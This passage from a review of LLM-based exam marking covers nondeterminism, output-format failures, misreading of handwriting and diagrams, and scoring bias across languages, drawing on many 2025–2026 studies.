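A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and a short mark is often a single token. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible token, such as 55% for "3" and 40% for "2". The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the answer in this example would get a 3 every time.

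The probabilities a model assigns to possible marks can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which may vary. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When marks of 2 and 3 are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model gives. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one changed word can also alter everything that follows.

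One machine should round the same way each time, so rounding alone does not explain why its results vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that helps explain this. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which numbers are added. A student's mark could therefore depend on how busy the server was. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that the probabilities generally varied more when four processors shared the work than when two did.

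Engineers can remove this variation on machines they control. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem". *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for getting identical results from different types of processor, though it runs more slowly.

A change of model can have a larger effect, as the ENEM audit showed for named upgrades. To detect unannounced changes as well, Sunkavalli had each model re-mark the same 12 essays during the study. Instead, this check showed that the provider had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through. A fixed version therefore protects an exam board only while the company keeps it available.

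The order of answers can also matter, as in the batch-marking experiments, unless each answer gets a new conversation.

| Cause of different marks | Does temperature 0 remove it? | Does a fixed model version remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | No |
| Rounding that varies with hardware or server load | No | No |
| Model updates | No | Yes, while the version is available |
| Order of answers in one conversation | No | No |

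A fixed random seed makes the random choices repeat, but it doesn't remove the other causes.

### A mathematics exam in chat apps

In their July 2026 mathematics study, Sapkota and Murshed gave commercial chat apps a set of about 28 exam scripts and encountered practical problems that accuracy figures don't measure. ChatGPT finished in one attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a usage limit, and the researchers had to tell it to continue. Gemini sometimes failed to find the file. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave inaccurate or unacceptable output on the full set, so the researchers split the scripts into three parts.

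Each workaround creates a new risk. An app that resumes after an interruption may skip a script or mark it twice. Splitting the scripts into batches may lead the model to apply a slightly different standard to each batch, so a student's mark could depend on which batch their script was in.

Some marks were missing. The results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the strict prompt cover 27 students instead of 28, as do Claude Sonnet 4.6's results for the last question. The researchers reported the smaller numbers instead of inventing marks to fill the gaps, which is good practice in a study, but in a real exam every student needs a mark.

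The published accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash also covers only the output that the researchers accepted after the failed attempts. A teacher who did not recognise the first output as bad would have got worse results. Sapkota and Murshed present this as practical experience, not a controlled comparison of products. They report no repeat runs, so the study can't show how stable each app's marks were or whether the same failures would happen again.

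### Preventing and counting failures

The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) forbids introductions, comments and any missing, extra or renamed criteria, but such instructions alone don't guarantee a valid reply. When Hasan and Lwowski used a prompt that asked for only the letter of the answer, Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly."

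Constrained output is more reliable because the software blocks any token that would break the required structure, so the model cannot omit a comma or rename a criterion. The model can still enter a wrong mark in the correct field, or reach its output limit before it finishes.

The required format can also affect the mark. Tonmoy and colleagues asked models for the mark before the justification. Yeadon and colleagues found that asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first cut its average error on the school and textbook questions from 18.5% of the available marks to 10.8%. When the model had the correct solution, reasoning first cut the error from 11.2% to 6.6%. However, a long reply that stops early may not include a mark.

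*OASIS* (2026) describes a platform that marks video, audio and text in two steps. A model first writes its assessment freely, and a second step converts this into marks and evidence in the required format. The developers report that free writing produces more detailed reasoning than a strict format, but they give no measurements. If the second step fails, the software can repeat it without assessing the work again. The second step might record the assessment incorrectly, so a reviewer needs access to both outputs.

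A range check should reject an impossible mark instead of quietly changing it. A mark of five out of four might mean full marks, but the model might also have marked out of ten or counted a criterion twice. The programs used by Tonmoy et al. and Hajizada et al. both reduce such marks to the maximum. Addition errors are easier to prevent because software can add up the criterion marks itself instead of using the model's total.

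Asking the model again may produce a valid reply, but it may also change the mark. The system in *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026) checks that each reply has the right structure and a mark from 0 to 10, and it retries at most twice. If it has several valid replies, it keeps the shortest to save time and money. When those replies contain different marks, the student gets the mark from the shortest one. It would be safer to send such disagreements to a human reviewer. Hajizada and colleagues' system also limits retries, and when they run out it flags the question for a person instead of dropping it.

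A good log contains the model's original reply, every repair and retry, the model version, the rubric and the time. Without the original reply, nobody can tell a mark the model gave from one the repair software added. Sapkota and Murshed also recommend recording failed uploads, interruptions and manual interventions, since these take up teachers' time.

Regularly re-marking a fixed set of answers can detect a change of model. Sunkavalli estimated that re-marking 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes in the ENEM study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. An exam board therefore has to decide how small a change it needs to detect before choosing the size of the set.

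Researchers should also keep failed outputs in their statistics. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) records separately whether each output followed the format and whether software could read the answer. In its main test on mathematics problems, all 792 outputs followed the format and software could read 789, but the accuracy figure included all 792. The researchers improved their answer-reading software during the study and rechecked every output, and no result changed.

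Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of replies that trigger a repair rule, along with results under at least two rules. For a marking system, this could mean reporting accuracy once with repaired marks and once with every format violation counted as an error. In a live exam, every candidate needs a mark, so someone has to mark the answers for which the system failed.

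## Tests on handwriting and diagrams

To mark handwritten work, a model must first work out what the student wrote or drew, either from a transcript or directly from the image. If it misreads the page, its reply is useless even when perfectly formatted.

### Two routes from page to mark

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes the transcription route in a university course. The software cuts each page into regions and converts the handwriting in each one to LaTeX, a notation for typing mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini then marks the text using the rubric and a reference solution. Processing each region separately reduces the risk that the working for one problem affects the mark for another.

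A transcript can easily lose small symbols and layout, and the marking model has no access to anything the transcript leaves out. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from a university circuits course. In their examples of transcription errors, "−V" becomes "V", and (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/16) becomes 8/(8 + 16), which changes two-thirds into one-third. Drawings are even harder to transcribe, because the transcript has to put into words which wire meets which component, which way each arrow points and where a line crosses an axis.

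A model that marks the image directly can use the layout, but only if the image keeps enough detail after software shrinks it. Tonmoy and colleagues limited images to 768 pixels on the long side for Pixtral and 1,280 for their other two large models. If the image showed a full A4 page, the 768-pixel limit would leave about 2.6 pixels per millimetre, so a decimal point half a millimetre wide would be little more than one pixel across.

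Models can also misread crossed-out work. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark scanned papers from a computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. One student circled the right option in a multiple-choice question, then crossed it out and circled a wrong one. The model gave the mark for the crossed-out answer. On another question in the same paper, it read the same kind of correction properly.

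In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested direct marking on 600 photographs of university students' work. They asked the model to transcribe each solution and apply the rubric in a single request. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the instructors' decisions on 96% to 99% of rubric items in a practice activity, and on 89% and 93% in two exam questions. The question with 89% agreement had five rubric items, so if errors were independent, only 56% of students would get the right decision on all five.

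The researchers attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading, but this figure seems to give all five questions equal weight. On the two exam questions, which produced most of the errors, misreading caused 71% and 75% of them. The rest came from applying the rubric wrongly.

Gemini ticked rubric items that the instructors had left blank about 2.5 times as often as it missed items they had ticked. It sometimes invented a correct answer. One student's photo was sideways, and the model reported a fully correct calculation that wasn't on the page. Its output also mentioned the rotation, which software could have used as a signal to send the script to a person.

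In the circuits study, by contrast, misreadings mostly led to students losing marks they deserved. A possible reason for the difference is that Gemini had the reference answer in its prompt while it read the page, so it could fill in an illegible line from that answer. When a separate program transcribes first, its errors reach the marking model as if they were the student's own mistakes.

There is little evidence on whether a single request or a staged system is better overall. Levine and colleagues used a single request because earlier work had found it more accurate than separate steps. *Sketch2Feedback* (2026) found that models given the image directly did better on free-body diagrams, which show the forces on an object, while a staged system did better on circuits. All the drawings were synthetic, so the result may not hold for students' sketches. An advantage of a staged system is that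 engineers can trace a failure to a particular stage.

### One wrong connection

Suppose a three-mark question asks students to draw a circuit with a cell, a switch and two lamps, in which the switch controls only lamp B. The rubric gives one mark for correct symbols, one for putting the lamps on parallel branches and one for a switch that controls only lamp B. P and Q are the ends of the cell, and R is the point between the switch and lamp B.

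| Component | Correct circuit connects it between | Student connects it between |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | P and Q | P and Q |
| Switch | P and R | P and R |
| Lamp B | R and Q | R and Q |
| Lamp A | P and Q | R and Q |

The student has joined lamp A to the wrong side of the switch, so opening the switch turns off both lamps. The answer deserves two marks. A model might describe it as "a cell, a switch and two lamps on parallel branches, drawn with standard symbols". That description is also true of the correct circuit, so a marker relying on it would probably give three marks.

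To mark this drawing correctly, a marker has to see that lamp A's wire joins the circuit at R, relate this to the question by working out that the switch now controls both lamps, and judge the circuit against the rubric, withholding exactly one mark. A failure at any of these steps could produce the same mark of three out of three.

In a similar, real case from AlGhamdi's exam, students had to draw what a graphics command produces from a list of five points. The command joins points in pairs, so the correct drawing has a line from point 1 to point 2, another from 3 to 4, and nothing attached to 5. One student joined point 4 to point 5 and wrote "not stripes" beside the drawing. The model gave full marks, apparently because it took the note as evidence of a correct answer. In other exam papers, it recognised the right shape but missed that the student had drawn it on the wrong axes.

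### Separating seeing from judging

Researchers can test whether a model has trouble reading handwriting and diagrams by giving it an accurate human description of the student's work. If its marking becomes much more accurate, it was having trouble with the image. Any remaining errors probably come from relating the work to the question or judging it.

Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Big Picture*, tried this with 150 drawings by American schoolchildren, such as number lines and shapes. Four models decided whether each drawing was correct, first from the image alone and then with a human description as well. The figures are kappas, which measure agreement corrected for chance:

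| Model | Image only | Image and human description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Two expert teachers who marked the drawings independently had a kappa of 0.45 with each other, but comparing the models' kappas with that figure probably overstates how well the models judged the drawings when given written descriptions. The models were compared with a final mark that a third teacher had helped to settle, which should be less noisy than one teacher's mark and therefore easier to agree with. The people who wrote the descriptions had also marked the drawings, so they may have been more likely to mention the details that decide the mark.

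The same models did much better on arithmetic. On 288 handwritten answers from Ghanaian middle schools, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 95% correctly although it read only 89% of the final answers correctly. Henkel and colleagues suggest that it used mathematical context to make up for poor reading. A simpler explanation is that about half of the answers were wrong, and a wrong answer misread as a different wrong answer still gets the right mark. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be misread, roughly half of the misreadings would not affect the mark, which gives about 95% accuracy.

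Sun and colleagues studied reading and judging separately on 513 of the circuit solutions. GPT-5.1 marked transcripts from different sources, while a graduate teaching assistant marked the handwritten work directly. The researchers compared the marks from both with an expert's.

| Source of the transcript | Transcripts with at least one error | Agreed with the expert on whether there was any mistake | Agreed on the exact deductions |
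|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| None (teaching assistant) | – | 83.6% | 81.3% |

GPT-5.1 marked almost as well from Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts as from the experts' transcripts. Only 7.6% of Gemini's transcription errors changed the mark. More accurate transcripts would therefore have helped little, and the gap between GPT-5.1 and the teaching assistant on exact deductions came from how answers were marked. The comparison may favour Gemini a little, because the experts made their transcripts by correcting drafts from an older Gemini model.

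These results seem to conflict with those on the schoolchildren's drawings, where misreading the images was a major problem. The results probably differ because a circuit solution contains equations as well as a diagram. Errors in reading symbols changed the mark about 20% of the time, while errors in describing diagrams often did so less than 10% of the time. A model that misreads the circuit can still give the right mark if the equations below it contain the answer, but it has nothing else to go on when the drawing is the whole answer.

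### How well models mark diagrams

*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with 1,015 student-style drawings made by 18 people in answer to 300 questions on geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. Each of 16 models was given the question, a correct reference diagram and a drawing, and had to judge whether the drawing was right. GPT-5 did best, with 78.4% correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 77.7%. Three non-experts averaged 83.3% on a sample of 160 drawings, and experienced teachers might well do better. The weakest models got about 53%, slightly less than the 54% that a program could get by rejecting every drawing.

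Wrong connections in physics drawings were among the errors that models identified most often. The models had more trouble with errors that can be found only by looking at the whole drawing, such as a wrong scale or a poor strategy for a geometric construction.

Models also differed in severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 26% of correct drawings and accepted 19% of wrong ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised wrongful rejections to 35% and cut wrongful acceptances to 14%. Overall accuracy fell for all three models that Su and colleagues tested this way, though by less than two percentage points for two of them. Yeadon and colleagues had found that reasoning first made marking much more accurate for text answers to physics questions. With a drawing, a model may misread the image early and base its reasoning on that mistake.

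A good overall result can hide poor marking of drawings, as it did in AlGhamdi's exam. On 20 papers, Claude Opus 4.6's totals correlated at 0.97 with the instructor's, and its marks for the drawing question, worth three of the 20 marks, agreed reasonably well with the instructor's (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.74). But when the model marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart, only five drawings got the same mark both times. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.52 for the drawing and 0.96 for the exam total.

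Claude's feedback was worse than its marks. It correctly explained the mistake in three of the 11 drawings that had lost marks. For every other type of question, it did so in over 90% of the answers that had lost marks. With so few drawings, the true rate could be from about 6% to 61%. The agreement figures are probably too high, because AlGhamdi calculated them after reviewing the disagreements and correcting some marks on both sides.

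Careful design can produce better results. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) tested a system on one Slovenian quiz from an electronics course with about 15 students. One of the quiz's three questions included a circuit sketch. Using either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, the system gave marks that differed from the lecturer's by an average of about eight points out of 100, with almost no overall bias.

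The system built by Perš and colleagues converts the lecturer's handwritten solution into text, has the model mark each answer three times separately, and merges the results. The lecturer's rules require it to judge circuits by their connections rather than their orientation on the page. It also checks that an answer exists before marking it, because models had occasionally invented content for a blank space. Without the lecturer's solution, GPT-5.2's average error rose to about ten points and its marks were six points too high on average. Perš and colleagues developed the system on a different course, which makes the test fairer, but they report only totals for the whole quiz, so the sketch could have been marked much less accurately than the written parts.

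The computer-drawn physics plots that Yeadon and colleagues tested also gave good results, but they avoid most of the difficulty of reading a sketch.

Results were much poorer in a study of short answers that combine text and diagrams. *How effective are VLMs in assisting humans* (Sil, Karnam and colleagues, 2026) used handwritten answers from six students to ten questions about vectors. Human markers gave 895 scores from 1 to 5 for how well the answers showed understanding of particular concepts, such as the direction of a vector. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed the handwriting, and nine models then scored the answers using the text and the diagrams.

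The best model, Molmo, gave the same score as the human markers 40% of the time, with a root-mean-square error of 1.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them about 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing at random among five scores. Giving Molmo the detailed rubric that the human markers had used lowered its accuracy to 32.5%. InternLM treated the meaning of two labelled vectors as unclear, although the diagram in the question showed it. LLaVA gave only ones and fives, the two scores that appeared as examples in the prompt.

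These failures are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. Eight of the nine models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Six students are also too few to represent a class. The task Sil and colleagues set was harder than marking, since a student can get a question right with a weak grasp of the concept.

### Why mistakes are harder to read

Models misread some students' work more than others'. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports how 11 models released in 2025 did on DrawEduMath, a collection of 2,030 images of American schoolchildren's answers to 188 mathematics problems. The models answer questions about each image, such as how many triangles the student drew or what errors the student made. Teachers wrote about 11,600 of the questions, and language models created about 44,400 from teachers' descriptions. Three models, two of them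 among the 11 tested, judge by majority vote whether each reply matches the reference answer.

All 11 models were less accurate at describing work that contained a mistake, by six to ten percentage points among answers to the same problem. This gap is in describing what is on the page, before the model has to judge it. The models were least accurate on questions about whether the work was correct.

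Students who make mistakes might also write less neatly. To test this, the lead author redrew 336 answers on a digital canvas, keeping their content and layout:

| Model | Gap between correct and mistaken work, original images | Gap after redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 points | 7.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |

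Untidy images may explain some of the gap for Claude, but they explain little of it for the other models.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards describing correct work. In one example, a student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint where a correct solution needed nine, and the model reported nine. On questions for which the researchers also had correct answers from other students, between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the models' wrong descriptions of mistaken work matched what most of those students had done. Some would match by chance, especially when the answer is a small number, so this bias probably explains fewer than a third of the misreadings. However, it fits well with the correct answers that Gemini invented from poor photographs.

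Poor image reading was only part of the problem. Adding teachers' written descriptions to the prompts made the models better at judging correctness, but they still did worse on these questions than they had on other kinds of question without any help. Even on yes/no questions about correctness, some models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some tended to report errors that weren't there, while others missed real ones.

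The paper applies the label "struggling" to individual answers, so a strong student who makes one slip counts as struggling on that question. But weak students make more mistakes in an exam, so more of their work is the kind that models read badly. If the model replaces a mistake with the expected answer, the student may gain a mark but lose the chance to learn what went wrong.

Models can also make the opposite error and reject correct work that is unusual. GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected a vector with every sign reversed, although Levine and colleagues' rubric explicitly accepted it. Models also marked rounded decimals wrong when the reference solution gave exact fractions. In the Ghanaian arithmetic test, GPT-4.1 rejected a correct final answer of 15 because the working above it was faulty, although a human marker would have accepted the answer for that task.

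### What a test set needs

An overall accuracy figure can hide these failures if most of the students' answers are correct. In the circuits study, about 72% of the solutions were correct, so a program that never found a mistake would have agreed with the expert about 72% of the time on whether a solution contained one. GPT-5.1, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts, agreed with the expert only 78% of the time. Lucy and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for students at different levels of proficiency. An exam board would also want to know how often a marking system accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work.

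The test set should include drawings that are almost right, such as pairs of circuits that differ by one connection. It should also include correct answers that look unlike the reference, such as circuits in a different orientation and geometric constructions that use another valid method. Crossings-out, rotated photographs, stray notes and blank spaces should be included because each has caused errors in the studies above. For at least some answers, people who don't know the marks should write accurate transcripts or descriptions, so that researchers can tell whether the AI misread an answer or misjudged it.

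Measuring rare failures requires many examples. If a model wrongly accepts 10 of 100 flawed drawings, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. To find the rate for each type of mistake, an exam board needs a sample of that size for every type.

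## Tests across languages

A model that reads every word on the page may still mark badly if it is weak in the language. How much this matters depends on what the exam measures. Suppose a student learning English answers the potato question: "By osmosis water is go out from potato cell, from weak solution to strong, through partially permeable membrane." A biology examiner should give all four marks because the answer makes every point in the rubric, but an examiner marking a test of written English should take marks off.

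Some tests measure only command of a language. *Automated Scoring of a German Written Elicited Imitation Test*, by Chifligarov, Laâguidi and colleagues, describes one in which learners of German see a sentence briefly and then write it from memory. National school essays, such as those in Estonia and Brazil, measure language and content together, so it is harder to tell whether a low mark for odd phrasing is fair.

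### Why accuracy may fall outside English

Models have much less text to learn from in most languages than in English. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), a paper about brand reputation, cites research finding that English dominates C4, a large collection of training text, and that most other languages each make up less than 1% of it. The paper also cites tests in which models answer the same questions in dozens of languages, and their accuracy drops sharply in the languages with the least text.

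Software also splits words in these languages into more tokens. In a study of Estonian school essays described below, each essay from the younger age group came to about 510 tokens. If students wrote the 200 words they were asked for, that is about two and a half tokens per word, roughly double the usual figure for English. Longer inputs cost more, and *BnMMLU* (2025), a test of general knowledge in Bangla, gave models no worked examples to save money.

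Handwriting adds another difficulty because general text-recognition software is designed mostly for printed Latin script and often reads Bangla poorly, according to *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla*. The developers used Google's software for English handwriting but a specialised program for Bangla.

When the rubric is in English and the answers are in another language, the model has to match meanings across the two. Students taught in two languages may also mix them, for example by putting an English scientific term in a Bangla sentence.

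Finally, there are few marked answers for training or checking a model. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) lists the main collections of marked short answers. The public ones are all in English, German, Portuguese, Japanese or Chinese.

### Bangla and Estonian

The Bangla system's marks agreed closely with teachers' marks. Twenty school teachers marked 259 answers out of 10, with one teacher per answer. A small Qwen model trained for the task had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the teachers and an average error of 0.73 marks. Claude Sonnet 4 had a correlation of 0.92 and an average error of 0.90 marks, and GPT-5.2 had 0.90 and 1.11.

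These results are weak evidence about marking real Bangla answers. Some of the 259 answers were in English, and the developers did not report results for each language separately. A language model wrote the answers to four set levels of quality, from nearly perfect to nonsense, which makes them easy to rank. No second teacher marked the answers, so there is no measure of how closely two teachers would agree.

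One model wrote the training answers and a second marked them, and some of the marks look too generous. One answer, written to be plausible but wrong, states that a computer's main job is to turn electronic signals into digital information. The second model gave it 4 out of 10, the same as a partly correct answer. A model trained on such marks could learn to reward wrong answers that sound technical.

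The Estonian evidence is better because it uses real students' work. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on essays from a 2024 national trial exam, written by 781 students in year 9 and 764 in year 12. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total of 27 marks. The models marked each criterion in a separate request.

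| Model | Year 9: average difference from human mark | Year 9: average error | Year 12: average difference from human mark | Year 12: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | +4.68 | 4.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | +1.73 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 was much more lenient with year 12 students than with year 9 students, although the two rubrics are very similar. Telling it to be less lenient lowered its year 12 marks by only about 0.4 on average. If an exam board had adjusted GPT-4.1's marks based on its leniency in year 9, the year 12 marks would still have been about three marks too high.

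Karjus and colleagues report that GPT-4o's totals for year 9 fell within the human range 67% of the time. The bottom of that range is the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion, and the top is the sum of the higher marks, so the range can be wider than the gap between the two human totals. For example, if one person gives 2 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 2, both totals are 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4.

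Their other human baseline is too strict. For each criterion, they compare the model's error with each marker's distance from the average of the two human marks, which includes that marker's own mark. If markers' errors are independent and equally large, a third human marker would be about 1.7 times as far from that average. A model that looks somewhat worse than the two markers may therefore be as accurate as a third human marker.

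Human marking of the real year 12 exam is far from perfect. In 2024, 60% of 96 appeals led to a higher mark, although students who appeal are more likely than others to have been marked too low.

Karjus and colleagues expect better results in languages such as English, but they did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the models' knowledge of Estonian. The Finnish geography study did not make this comparison either. *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025) reports that large open-weight models were consistently accurate at deciding whether short Latvian and Lithuanian answers matched a correct one, while smaller models were less reliable. The researchers created the answers by altering text according to set rules, so real students' answers may be harder to judge.

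### The same text in 23 languages

The clearest way to isolate the effect of language is to have a model mark the same content in several languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, though with replies to chatbot requests rather than student answers. Professional translators had put the replies into 22 languages besides English.

The models marked replies in unfamiliar languages more generously than replies in familiar ones. Four prompted models rated the replies from 1 to 5, and their average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously rated languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest ratings, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini showed gaps of about 0.6 points.

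The researchers also tested four reward models, which developers use to score replies when training chatbots. Languages with a smaller share of web text tended to get higher average scores from these models (rank correlation −0.81). Models tended to give higher scores when the text was less predictable to them, but this explained only part of the difference between languages.

A model can rank replies well within each language and still apply a different standard to each. Pairwise accuracy, the share of cases in which a model picked the better of two replies, was often above 90%. But when the researchers set one pass mark for all languages, which about half of the replies met overall, reward models' pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. If the same is true of student answers, candidates taking an exam in one language could pass more often than those taking it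 in another, even when their answers are equally good.

This bias also complicates research that uses one model to judge another. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested models' general image understanding in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. Tasks included listing the objects in a photograph and describing how they relate to one another, but the models did not mark any student work. GPT-4o scored 88.9% in English, 85.7% in Swahili and 82.5% in Urdu on describing relationships between objects.

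Those gaps are fairly small, but the scores came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which may have been more generous in Swahili and Urdu. In the detailed results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's score is almost always exactly 3.7 points above GPT-4o-mini's, whatever the task or language. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Even if they are right, describing a photograph in Swahili is a different skill from reading a Swahili exam script and applying a rubric to it.

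### German short answers

In 2026, the BEA workshop ran a competition to mark German school students' short answers in science and mathematics using written rubrics. According to *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best systems were language models adapted to the task. The winning team, from the research institute IWM (*AI grades student answers*, 2026), trained Qwen models on marked answers, turned the rubrics into checklists and decision trees, and had several models vote. Another team had a model write its own marking prompt from marked examples (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026, *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*). Answers to questions absent from the training data remained difficult to mark.

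*ALICE* expands the competition's data to 16,572 answers across 112 questions. To measure how difficult new questions are for a model, Sun, Gombert and colleagues kept 22 questions out of training. They report macro-F1, which scores how accurately a model identifies the answers at each level of the rubric and averages those scores with equal weight. A perfect score is 100.

| What the model judged | Best trained model, familiar questions | Best trained model, new questions | Best prompted model, new questions |
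|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of scientific concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills such as reasoning | 71.8 | 65.4 | 60.3 |

Training gave only a small advantage on new questions, which matter most to an exam board that writes a new paper every year. The best prompted models were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger prompted model might well beat the trained ones, which had at most about three billion parameters.

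When GPT-5-mini had only the names of the levels, it scored 43.3 for judging correctness on new questions. Its score rose to 64.0 when it also had each question's own rubric, which described what an answer at each level should contain. This large improvement fits the earlier explanation of why rubrics helped with computer commands but not with psychology essays.

German is one of the languages with the most text on the web, so these results may not carry over to Bangla or Swahili. The study also has no matching set of English answers, so it can't show whether the models would have marked answers on the same science better in English.

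### Brazilian exam essays

Models for marking ENEM, Brazil's national exam, are usually trained on practice essays, like those in Sunkavalli's severity audit. This is because the authorities publish only a few official essays, all with perfect marks. *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays* (Rossman, Silveira and Mauá, 2026) tests whether these models can mark the real exam, using 157 official essays collected from volunteers, 114 for training and 43 for testing. The figures below are QWKs averaged over ENEM's five criteria.

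| Model | Trained on practice essays only | Trained on practice essays, then official ones | Trained on official essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.391 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| BERTuguês | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.174 |
| BERTimbau | 0.343 | 0.449 | 0.155 |

Models trained on practice essays could mark official ones to some extent, but not well enough for a real exam. GPT-4o averaged 0.330 without any training on essays. Practice essays were still useful for training, since models trained on 114 official essays alone were much worse.

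The benefit of adding the official essays is less clear. Agreement rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and criterion, but with only 43 test essays, most of the changes could be due to chance. The one statistically significant change was a small fall in agreement, from 0.03 to zero.

The test probably understates how well the models would do on a typical group of candidates. Most volunteers were university students with high marks, and a narrow range of marks tends to lower QWK. On one criterion, BERTimbau trained only on official essays gave almost every essay the full 200 points. That was the correct mark for 27 of the 43 essays, but the model's QWK was slightly below zero. Official marks are also averages that can fall between the 40-point steps the models use, so sometimes a model could not give the correct mark.

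Barbosa and Mauá (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Brazilian Portuguese*, obtained higher agreement on 385 practice essays marked by two experts. The models marked essays on topics absent from their training data. The last column gives an estimate of the best QWK that any marker could reach with one expert, using Uto's assumption that the experts' errors are independent.

| Criterion | QWK between the two experts | Best of 15 models | Estimated ceiling |
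|---|---|---|---|
| Formal written Portuguese | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Understanding and developing the topic | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Argument | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Cohesion | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Proposed solution to the problem | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The best models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. There was little room for improvement on argument. But the best model differed from one criterion to another, and choosing the best model for each after seeing the results gives higher figures than a single system would achieve. The experts' figures also probably cover the whole collection, while the models' cover only the test essays, so small differences between the columns mean little.

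### Second-language writers and dialect speakers

Even in a language with plenty of training text, people can write in ways that are rare in that text. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a trained version of Gemma 3 mark 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays covered 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays for each. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official markers, with a QWK of 0.70. Putting every essay in the medium band would have matched the official markers 54% of the time.

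Within each band, the model gave higher marks to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. Gayed treats this as a bias linked to first language, but it may instead reflect differences in essay quality within each band, because the bands are wide. The middle one covers official marks from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, and the exact marks are not public. Official markers put 61% of German speakers' essays in the top band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so German speakers' other essays were probably closer to the upper limit of the middle band, in which case a fair marker would also have given them higher marks.

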